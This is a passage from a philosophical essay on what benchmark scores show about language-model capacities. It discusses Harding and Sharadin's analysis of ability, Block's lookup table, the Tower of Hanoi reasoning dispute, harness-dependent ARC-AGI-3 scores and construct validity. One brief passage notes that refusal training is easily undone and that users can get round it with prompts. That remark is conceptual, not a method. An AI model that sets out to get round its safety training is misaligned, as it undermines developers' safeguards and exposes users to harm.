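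An account must also separate having a capacity from showing it. Linguists and cognitive scientists call this the distinction between *competence* and *performance*, which Harding and Sharadin trace to Noam Chomsky's 1965 work. Kevin doesn't lose his eye for vases in dim light, though he may make more mistakes. Similarly, a language model often does better when the prompt contains a few solved examples, or when it writes out intermediate steps, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

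Finally, success must not be a coincidence. Kevin might judge every vase correctly because he has seen them all before and memorised which were forgeries. Or he might be sorting worn vases from well-preserved ones, and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Neither case would show that he can detect forgeries.

In Harding and Sharadin's example for language models, a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. In a variant, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 before giving the same sum, and the model happens to answer 57. Both answers are correct, but we would not count either as evidence that the model can add.

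### Why success under some conditions is not enough

The first two requirements suggest a simple definition, which Harding and Sharadin call the "orthodox" analysis. A model is able to do something if there are *some* background conditions in which it does it reliably. They think most people who work on machine learning have roughly this in mind. In a notation of our own, let $S$ be success on a query, $B$ a set of background conditions, and $r$ the required success rate. The orthodox analysis says that a model has the capacity if

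$$P(S \mid B) \geq r \quad \text{for some } B$$

This analysis gives the right result for Kevin in the dark, since he succeeds once the lights are on. But Kevin the memoriser also succeeds reliably on the vases he has seen, so the analysis implies that he has an ability he may lack.

A model told to output 57 gets every sum wrong that doesn't come to 57, so it isn't reliable and doesn't yet count against the orthodox analysis. But a prompting strategy can be any rule, including one that puts the right answer in every prompt. For 23 and 34, the user types "Whatever I ask, output 57", and for 24 and 34 she types "Whatever I ask, output 58". A model that can copy numbers but can't add them would score 100%. Harding and Sharadin call conditions like these "gerrymandered", and nothing in the orthodox analysis excludes them.

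### Trying without a will

Their solution adds a condition about trying. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) recounts how philosophers have long analysed human abilities in this way. G. E. Moore proposed in 1912 that someone can do a thing, in the sense that matters for free will, if they would do it if they chose to. But people do some things without choosing to, and they sometimes fail to do things they choose to do and are able to do. Later philosophers mostly replaced "if they chose to" with "if they tried".

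Trying, as usually understood, means intentionally doing what one thinks is needed. But we also ascribe abilities to things that don't try to do anything. One of Kittle's examples is that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture.

Harding and Sharadin avoid the problem by giving "trying" a special meaning. A model tries to add when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. They take no position on whether models have intentions. One explanation is better than another if it better predicts what the model would have done with different inputs. Their analysis then says that a model has a capacity if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. If $T$ stands for trying, we can write this as

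$$P(S \mid T, B) \geq r \quad \text{for some } B$$

To find out whether a model was trying, they propose changing the input in two ways:

- A *relevant* change alters the query, for example by replacing 23 with 24. The output should change.
- An *irrelevant* change leaves the query alone, for example by replacing "+" with "plus". The output should stay the same.

A model told to output 57 fails the first part, because it still answers 57 when the sum becomes 24 + 34. A model told to pick a random number will probably fail the second, because it may give a different number when only the wording has changed.

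Harding and Sharadin turn this into a procedure for testers:

1. Choose what counts as the capacity and generate many queries.
2. Run them under several sets of background conditions.
3. Discard every output that was not an attempt, using a test chosen in advance.
4. Check whether, under any of these conditions, the model reliably succeeds on the queries that remain.

The distinction also helps explain why prompts matter. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples in a prompt work partly by getting the model to attempt the right task. Asking for intermediate steps instead makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

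### Where the test for trying goes wrong

Taken literally, the test fails some models that add perfectly. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 changes the query, but the answer is still 57. A change should therefore count as relevant only if it changes the *correct answer*. The comparison should also ignore harmless differences in wording, or a model that answers "57" to one phrasing and "The sum is 57" to another would not count as trying.

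A model can also pass the test while doing something else. Suppose a model misreads the plus sign and multiplies. It answers 782 to 23 + 34 and 816 to 24 + 34, and gives the same answers when we write "plus", so it passes both parts of the test for trying to add. Since its answers are wrong, a tester would conclude that it tried to add and couldn't, when it might add well if asked differently. Harding and Sharadin's broader definition handles this case correctly, because "it is multiplying" predicts the answers far better than "it is adding badly". The two-part test compares explanations only roughly, and Harding and Sharadin say that other tests may be needed.

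Prompts that contain the answers are harder to deal with. If we change the numbers in the question but leave "output 57" in place, we can easily see that the model is copying. But Harding and Sharadin also say that testers should only make changes that produce the sort of input the model will meet in use. If every prompt in use comes with its own correct answer, testers couldn't use a prompt with the wrong answer to reveal the copying. Harding and Sharadin accept something like this for narrow abilities. An auctioneer could employ Kevin to detect forgeries among vases he has already seen, even if he can't detect them in general. But to support a claim about a general ability to add, testers should allow the unusual input.

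In ordinary logic, "if it tries, it succeeds" is true of anything that never tries, so UNIFORM, which never tries, would count as able to add. The procedure avoids this absurdity by counting only attempts, and UNIFORM makes none. A milder version of the problem arises when a model rarely tries. If it tries on 50 of 500 queries and gets 45 of them right, it succeeds on 90% of its attempts but 9% of the queries. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about claims that rest on a narrow range of attempts. A tester should report both numbers, because someone who discards enough failures as "not really trying" can make almost any model look capable.

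A version of this difficulty arises for people, as in an example Kittle takes from Keith Lehrer. Larry has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would succeed in taking one if he tried, but his aversion makes him unable to try, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one. Harding and Sharadin mention a repair that Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017. It requires that some action be practically available to the agent and that this action would bring about the result. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce the text that performs it. Kittle argues that the repaired analysis of human ability doesn't escape Lehrer's objection.

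### Dispositions that something else hides

Another tradition treats abilities as dispositions, like the solubility of sugar. Jaster (2020) explains in *Agents' Abilities* that sugar is disposed to dissolve even if nobody ever puts it in water, and that people likewise have abilities they aren't using. Some philosophers conclude that an ability is a disposition to do something when properly motivated.

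Philosophers call a disposition *masked* when it is present but something stops it from showing when its usual trigger occurs. A fragile vase packed in thick bubble wrap may survive a fall, but it is still fragile. If we define fragility as "it would break if someone dropped it", the wrapping seems to make the vase less fragile, when it only protects the vase.

Harding and Sharadin apply the idea to content filters, separate programs that stop a chatbot's users from seeing harmful replies. Suppose a filter catches all the hate speech a model writes. The model and filter together can't produce hate speech for a user, but the model still has the general ability to do so. The filter masks that ability, and without the filter the model would produce hate speech for users.

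Training a model to refuse is a less clear case, because the mask is inside the model. Developers often do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards replies that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin think this training usually leaves a model's harmful abilities intact but makes the model less likely to try to use them. They point out that it changes the model only slightly, further training easily undoes it, and users can get round it with suitable prompts.

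They admit that if no prompt could ever bring out the ability after the training, it would seem natural to say that the training had removed it, although their analysis might still count it as present. They also suggest that if a very small amount of further training brings an ability out, the original model probably had it already. This evidence weakens as the amount of training grows, since with enough training a model could learn the skill from scratch.

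Jaster argues instead that having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. For language models, this could lead to a different conclusion from Harding and Sharadin's. A model might add correctly 98% of the time with one odd prompt and 20% of the time with 99 ordinary ones. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model can add, because one favourable set of conditions is enough. On a view like Jaster's, the answer depends on which situations count and how much. Someone checking whether a model can help to build a weapon should care about the odd prompt, because an attacker could find it, while someone choosing a bookkeeping assistant should care more about the ordinary ones. I don't think there's a further fact about which of them is using "can" correctly.

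### Block's lookup table

All of these accounts start from what a model does, or would do, in various situations. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no amount of such behaviour could guarantee intelligence. He was arguing against a refined version of Turing's idea, according to which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone types.

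Block imagined a machine that stores every possible typed conversation, up to, say, an hour long, in which one side's contributions are sensible. When a person types a first remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues this way for the whole hour. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, because any intelligence its answers display belongs to the people who wrote them.

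A common reply is that nobody could build such a table. Suppose there are just 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, and a conversation has 30 turns. The table would need to cover $1{,}000^{30} = 10^{90}$ sequences of remarks, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

Block accepted that the machine might be impossible in practice. He was objecting to a claim about what intelligence *is*, so he needed only a machine that is possible in principle. If intelligence were just the capacity to converse sensibly, even an imaginary machine with that capacity would be intelligent.

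The size of the table matters much more when we ask about evidence. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that a long enough conversation can rule out a stored table for all practical purposes, because there are physical limits on how much information a machine can hold. Passing such a test could give very strong statistical evidence that the machine doesn't just look its answers up, though it would not logically prove intelligence.

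This reply does not apply to narrow tests. There are only $90 \times 90 = 8{,}100$ ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and any phone could store all their sums. A table for a 500-question benchmark needs only 500 entries. Although Block's machine is impossible to build for open-ended conversation, it would be easy to build for most benchmarks, and contamination can turn a model into something like it for the questions on a test.

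A behaviourist can also insist that Block's machine *is* intelligent. She might say that our intuitions come from machines we have encountered, and are no guide to a table larger than the universe. I find it hard to believe that a machine that only searches a list is intelligent. But both sides accept that the machine can hold a sensible conversation, so their disagreement is about the word "intelligent".

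Harding and Sharadin's analysis gives different answers depending on which capacity we ask about. They note that if Kevin has memorised every Ming vase, it seems fair to say that he can detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, the table of 8,100 sums can add two-digit numbers, although it can't add 123 and 34, and Block's machine can converse. The machine would also pass their two-part test for trying, as long as its stored replies changed when the meaning of a remark changed. They concede that a purely behavioural test can't distinguish two capacities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions, such as understanding and mere sensitivity to which words occur together. For those, they would look inside the model.

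Behaviour can establish that a model can do a kind of task, if testers have tried a wide range of tasks and excluded coincidence, but it doesn't logically entail that the model does the task by reasoning. Whether we need the stronger claim depends on our purpose. Someone who wants correct sums may not care how the model gets them, unless she plans to give it untested sums.

### What failure shows: "The Illusion of Thinking"

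If having a capacity requires only that a model succeed under *some* conditions, a failed test doesn't establish that the model lacks the capacity, because the test conditions may have been unsuitable. Repeated failure under other conditions makes inability more likely, but a tester can't try them all. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, the tester concludes that a model is unable if no suitable conditions exist, but the procedure has no rule for when to stop looking for them.

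A dispute in June 2025 shows how hard this can be. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $N$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

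On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models were ahead at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain point the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. Many readers took the paper to show that these models can't really reason.

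A reply soon appeared, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, by Alex Lawsen and Anthropic's model Claude Opus, which was listed as first author. Lawsen later said that he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections were serious.

In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple team included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, nothing could meet the success condition for those queries, so the failures were not evidence of inability.

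The other objection was that long solutions don't fit within the models' output limits. This is true of the largest puzzles, but it can't be the whole explanation. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, which is over 160,000 tokens at even 5 tokens a move, and the Apple team allowed 64,000. But accuracy had already fallen to zero at around 10 discs, where the solution takes only about 10,000 tokens at 10 tokens a move.

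The scoring may explain some of the rest, because the Apple team counted a solution as correct only if every move was correct. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and slips are independent, it completes 5 discs about 97% of the time, 10 discs about 36% of the time and 15 discs almost never. A person who fully understood the puzzle might also slip somewhere in a thousand moves, and we'd call that a failure of performance. But rare slips don't explain every failure. The Apple team reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, was nearly perfect on a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a solvable version of River Crossing that takes only 11 moves.

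Lawsen's reply also reported that models did well when asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. But writing a program that solves the puzzle is a different ability from carrying out the moves one at a time, and many programmers would be much better at the first. A tester has to decide before she starts which of the two counts as "reasoning", and choose her tasks accordingly.

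Later that summer, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated parts of the study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They restricted River Crossing to solvable cases, and the models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they let the models work through the puzzle in stages so no single answer had to be very long, but the models still struggled at around 8 discs.

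The evidence therefore supported a narrower claim than the original, that those models were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand. The output limit explained only part of this failure. The River Crossing collapse mostly disappeared. These results didn't establish that the models couldn't reason, and they are no guide to what current models can do, since all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

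### Weights, or weights with a harness

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which is determined by its architecture and its *weights* (the numbers set during training). The function takes a list of tokens and scores every possible next token. Other software turns text into tokens, picks one of the candidates as the next token, and repeats the process.

They treat the surrounding software as part of the background conditions, though they regard this as largely a matter of convention. They count software as part of the model to the extent that testers keep it the same in every test. When the software is very elaborate, such as when it chains together many calls to a model, they think it makes sense to speak of a new model.

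In September 2026, the choice made a large difference to a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how efficiently the player solves the games compared with people, not just on how many it solves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. It released both results on the day the model launched.

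The *Standard* harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses features that the model's developer designed for it. In Astra's case, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize tried both at every level of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

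| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, but it changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, where the model oddly does better with no effort than with low effort. The worst result in the right-hand column is 34 points above the best in the left-hand column.

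OpenAI had complained about the benchmark's harness five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

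There is a good case that the Standard harness masks Astra's ability, as a dark room masks Kevin's. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's own work and, as far as ARC Prize describes it, contains no hints about the games. If someone made Kevin forget his reasoning after each glance at a vase, we would expect him to do worse, but we wouldn't conclude that he knew less about vases. Harding and Sharadin's account also favours the higher score, since they recommend comparing models under whichever conditions suit each one best, provided the model is really attempting the task.

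ARC Prize reasonably answers that it wants to compare models when each must decide for itself what to write down, and it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Deciding what to remember is a useful skill. If we count it as part of the task, the Standard harness measures a skill that the Provider Adapter partly handles for the model. The same feature of a test can therefore be a background condition for one capacity and part of another.

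I would therefore say that Astra's weights can support nearly perfect play on these games when the software preserves the model's reasoning, but that Astra is much less reliable when it has to work from its own notes. An average of the two scores would not describe its performance under either condition. The first result is more useful to people who will use Astra with similar software, while the second is better for comparing it with models that ARC Prize tested in the same way.

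People confused the two almost immediately. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. Many reports then compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW acknowledges that its own coverage did this. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

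Some harnesses contribute much more than memory. ARC Prize also ran Astra in one called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it built a program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, from 30.2% to clearing every level. How much credit Claude deserves for that depends on what the harness supplied. A harness that only stored the model's own notes would have removed an obstacle, while one with a built-in method for searching through possible moves would have done part of the work itself.

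Sometimes the additional component is another model. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026 and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. Excluding them makes sense for measuring what Fable itself can do, but a customer who buys the whole system, including the fallback, would want to know how it did on those nine tasks.

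## How an inference from a score to a capacity is justified

A tester who reports a model's score together with the harness still needs a reason to infer from the score a claim such as "this model can reason". Psychologists have long had the same problem with people, because nobody can observe a person's reasoning ability directly. They call such an attribute a *construct*, and a test has *construct validity* to the degree that its scores support claims about the construct. Psychologists disagree about where that support comes from.

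### Three accounts of construct validity

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three influential accounts of construct validity. To see how they differ, suppose a test asks a model to continue 500 number sequences, such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and the model gets 400 right. Does the test measure reasoning?

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, a web of lawlike relations that connects constructs to each other and to things people can observe. Hempel, the critic of Bridgman's operationalism, pictured theoretical constructs as knots and the laws between them as threads. For Cronbach and Meehl, part of what "reasoning" means is that people who are good at it solve more logic puzzles and tend to have good working memory, the ability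 to hold information in mind while using it. The sequence test is valid if its scores relate to other scores as the network predicts.

In 2004, Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, since temperature is real and a higher temperature makes the mercury rise. The sequence test would measure reasoning in models only if models had such an attribute and having more of it caused them to solve more sequences.

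Samuel Messick, writing in 1989, and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. To justify a conclusion, the tester states it, lists the assumptions that connect it to the score, and gives evidence for each. The tester needs little evidence to conclude that a model will solve about 80% of similar sequences, but much more to conclude that it can check legal arguments.

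| Account | What has to exist | What would count against the sequence test |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | Relations among scores that fit the theory | Its scores have nothing to do with scores on logic puzzles |
| Borsboom and colleagues | An attribute that causes the scores | Something else, such as familiarity with the items, causes the differences |
| Messick and Kane | Only what the particular conclusion requires | An assumption behind the conclusion turns out to be false |

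These accounts can be compatible. Freiesleben and Zezulka read Borsboom's kind of account as being about what validity is, and Kane's as being about how people can establish it. A test could measure a real attribute before anyone had a good argument that it did.

Freiesleben nevertheless recommends Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models. He thinks Borsboom's is too demanding, because it's unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute instead of just behaving as reasoners do. Researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition. A follower of Borsboom could answer that nobody should then talk about measuring a model's reasoning. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, since words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do.

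That reply isn't quite fair to Borsboom, who can agree that a score is useful for prediction and still deny that it measures reasoning. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain but doesn't measure it.

Freiesleben objects that Kane's account says little about what the construct *is*. *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of why this matters. Researchers often test whether a model has a "theory of mind", an understanding of other people's mental states, by giving it stories in which a character believes something false and asking what the character believes. But psychologists usually distinguish understanding beliefs from understanding emotions, and these stories test only beliefs. A tester could support every step from the model's answers to "it understands false beliefs" and still not know how much of theory of mind she had left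 out. To know that, she needs a theory of the whole construct. Kane accepts this for theoretical constructs and says that inferences about them typically need a nomological network.

### Reasoning in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Freiesleben takes his network for reasoning from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which many psychologists regard as the best-supported account of how human mental abilities relate to each other. The theory has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow abilities, which Freiesleben treats as tasks, such as continuing sequences or judging syllogisms (arguments like "all whales are mammals, all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air"). The middle level consists of broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top level is a single general factor, *g*, which psychologists introduced because people who do well on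 one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

A researcher who followed Freiesleben's procedure would start with this network, before writing any test items. She would then build a benchmark for each task and check three things:

- *Content validity*: the items represent the task, and the models have not seen them in training.
- *Concurrent validity*: two independently built tests of the same task give scores that agree closely.
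- *Criterion validity*: if people use the score to predict something, such as how well a model fills in tax forms, it does predict it.

Next she would combine the task scores $s_k$ into a reasoning score, using weights $w_k$ that add up to 1:

$$R = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Suppose she gives sequences a weight of 0.4, and syllogisms and planning problems 0.3 each. A model that scores 80, 70 and 50 on them gets $32 + 21 + 15 = 68$ for reasoning. The calculation alone doesn't justify calling this average a measure of reasoning. Correlations between scores across many models might, so she computes those next. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate with working memory (*convergent* evidence) but not with emotional intelligence (*discriminant* evidence). If the correlations differ from these predictions, she has to revise either the benchmarks or the network.

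Most benchmark designers do much less than this. The requirement for discriminant evidence is especially useful because a "reasoning" benchmark whose scores mostly reflect legal knowledge would have trouble meeting it.

A correlation describes a group of models, while people usually want to know about one. A positive correlation between reasoning and working-memory scores allows exceptions, just as some tall people weigh very little. Freiesleben says that a model with a very high reasoning score and a very low working-memory score would create a mismatch with the theory. But one such model is a reason to look more closely at that model, and doesn't show that the test or the network is wrong.

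The other difficulty is that a researcher who can revise either the test or the theory never has to admit that her benchmark doesn't measure reasoning. A failed prediction shows that at least one of a set of assumptions is wrong, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Freiesleben advises suspecting the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. Writing down the expected correlations before running the models would also help.

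### Are correlations enough?

Borsboom thought that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". For example, readings from bathroom scales correlate with height because taller people tend to be heavier, but the scales don't measure height.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench. Its designers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. If those other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the correlation counts against the claim. All of the benchmarks, including IntelliBench, might instead reflect how much computation went into training each model.

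A simple calculation shows how strong such a correlation could be. Suppose scores for reasoning and working memory each have a correlation of 0.8 with training computation and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other is then

$$0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$$

A researcher who expected reasoning and working memory to be correlated would count this correlation as a success, even though it comes entirely from the size of the training runs.

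Discriminant evidence offers some protection. If training computation also raised scores for emotional intelligence, those would correlate with reasoning too, and Freiesleben's network would have made a false prediction. But CHC puts a general factor at the top precisely because most mental abilities correlate. For most pairs of abilities it therefore predicts the same thing as the dull explanation, that bigger training runs make models better at everything. (What such a general factor would mean for models is a question about whole suites of benchmarks.)

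Freiesleben replies to Borsboom that if a real attribute causes the scores, it should produce systematic correlations, so the right correlations are at least necessary for inferring that attribute. Even if no such attribute exists, Freiesleben argues, a good fit between theory and data partly justifies describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology.

This concedes Borsboom's main point. The network can expose a bad test, but something other than reasoning may still produce the scores on a test that passes. Whether that matters depends on the claim. A company that wants to predict which models will do well on planning problems can rely on the correlations alone, as long as the new models resemble those already tested. But the correlations don't justify concluding that a model did well *because* it reasons.

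Borsboom asks for evidence about what causes test scores, and researchers can gather more of it with models than with people. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can change the answer options or their order for the same model, and can give several models the same extra training before a test. If two models' scores become equal after this training, the original gap was probably due to a difference in practice.

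### Tests calibrated on people

Sühr and colleagues also object to borrowing tests from human psychology at all. If a heart-rate monitor clipped to a robot's arm showed 0, nobody would conclude that the robot had died. A psychological test likewise produces a score for anything that answers it, but psychologists worked out what the score means by studying a particular human population.

Write $X_i$ for the answer to item $i$ and $\xi$ for the trait that the test is supposed to measure. A simple measurement model is

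$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is a baseline for the item, $\lambda_i$ (the *factor loading*) is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Psychologists estimate the baselines and loadings from people's answers. To use the test on another group $g$, they need *measurement invariance*:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

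$F$ is the distribution of answers. The equation means that once we know someone's level of the trait, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answers.

The inference from a score to a capacity could fail for language models when test items are familiar from training. The sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 is the start of the Fibonacci numbers, which will have appeared many times in a model's training data. The model may therefore continue the sequence correctly when a person who reasons equally well would not. If familiarity adds 10 points to the model's score and nothing to the person's, and both get 80%, the person is the better reasoner.

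Personality tests are a more extreme case. On a common type of questionnaire, people rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5, and the scoring is reversed for some statements. Suppose a model answers 4 to everything. It gets 4 for "is talkative" and, after reversal, $6 - 4 = 2$ for "tends to be quiet", for an average of 3. In one reference sample, human averages on the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A model that ignores the questions can therefore appear to have a typical human personality.

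Even comparisons between models can go wrong in this way. MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. If extra training raised a model's law score by 10 points and lowered its chemistry score by 50, the model would get about 176 more law questions right and about 152 fewer chemistry questions. Its average across all questions would go up, but it would be strange to say it had become more intelligent.

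Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a test of a human trait as a measurement of that trait without new validation. "Ontological" seems too strong, because they show only that the usual evidence for personality in language models is very weak, and they admit that nobody can prove that models lack it.

Their objection affects Freiesleben less than it might seem, since he also thinks that researchers can't simply give models existing human tests, partly because the items may be in the training data. He borrows the network rather than the tests, so that "reasoning" keeps roughly the meaning it has when people apply it to each other. But he allows that the network for models may differ from the human one, and he says that researchers with different networks have different conceptions of reasoning. If the networks do differ, the word "reasoning" will mislead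 the readers he wanted to protect.

Sühr and colleagues would let researchers define new traits for models, but they want any claim about a trait with a clear human counterpart to fit the network of relationships established for that trait in humans. If "reasoning" scores in models relate to nothing that reasoning relates to in people, researchers should use another word for what the scores measure.

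Either approach needs a population of models to study, and that population is hard to define. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. Fifty slightly retrained copies of one model are not much more informative than one person taking a test fifty times, yet they could dominate a correlation.

### The assumptions between a score and a conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane and leave the question of what exists mostly open. Their scheme is

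$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Suppose a researcher wants to draw a conclusion $I$ from $M(F)$, the benchmark results of a set of models $F$. She states $I$ exactly, works out which additional assumptions $A$ would make it follow from $M(F)$, and looks for evidence for and against each assumption. Then she usually has to go back and weaken the conclusion.

Broad conclusions take several steps, and each step has its own conditions:

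| Step | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on more items from the same source | The items are independent of the model, form a random sample and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would score about the same on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about others |
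| Conceptualisation | It performs about that well at the task in general | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, the data represent its full range, and the metric reflects success |

The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. If one fails, the conclusion may still be true, but this argument no longer supports it. Kane compared the steps to the spans of a bridge, where one collapse stops the traffic. An argument can also be risky even if each step is fairly safe. If each of the three steps independently has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all three are sound is only about 73%.

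For a construct such as reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka also require a plausible theory of the construct and how it relates to other constructs, and a test that samples the behaviour the theory connects with it. A nomological network could supply that theory, so Freiesleben's preferred account fits within their scheme.

The scheme doesn't show which assumptions are true, and its condition for extrapolation, that scores are similar on the relevant alternatives, is nearly the conclusion the researcher wants to establish. In practice she tries a few other benchmarks and infers that the rest would give similar scores, so the argument is only as good as her selection. Still, writing the assumptions down lets critics challenge them one at a time.

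### ImageNet and its rebuilt test set

Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, where a program has to identify what is in a photograph. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Researchers took this as evidence of progress in image classification generally.

For generalisation, the main worry was that researchers had used the same test images for years. Each team could build on methods that had scored well, so the models were no longer independent of the test. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this in 2019 by collecting new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and running well-known models on them. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same.

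The gap between scores on the old and new tests was smaller for newer and more accurate models. If the gap came from researchers fitting their models to the old test, it should have been larger for these models, because their designers had had more time to learn from earlier results. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed it to subtle differences in how the two sets of images were collected. This makes it harder to treat the scores as absolute levels of ability, since even a careful attempt to collect more images of the same kind produced a noticeably harder test.

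The evidence on extrapolation is similar. Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet-trained models on other image-classification tasks and found that they ranked in almost exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Researchers who built new image collections found that accuracy dropped substantially but model rankings stayed stable. Small distortions of the images, however, can make accuracy fall sharply.

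Conceptualisation depends more on argument than on data. ImageNet's 1,000 categories are an odd selection of what there is to see in the world, since they include 90 breeds of dog that the organisers added to make the test harder. Each image has one official label, although about 20% could reasonably have several, so the organisers let a program make five guesses and counted it right if one matched. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a program could answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer and get full marks. Another program could name two other types of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign for a picture of a dog in a street, and score zero.

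They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at image classification, but not claims about how good any of them is.

### Why an order can survive when the scores fall

Suppose model A scores $s_A$ on the old test and loses $d_A$ points on the new one, and model B scores $s_B$ and loses $d_B$. A's new lead is

$$(s_A - d_A) - (s_B - d_B) = (s_A - s_B) - (d_A - d_B)$$

So A stays ahead as long as the *difference* between the two drops is smaller than its old lead. A claim about A's level is justified only if $d_A$ itself is close to zero, which is a much stronger requirement.

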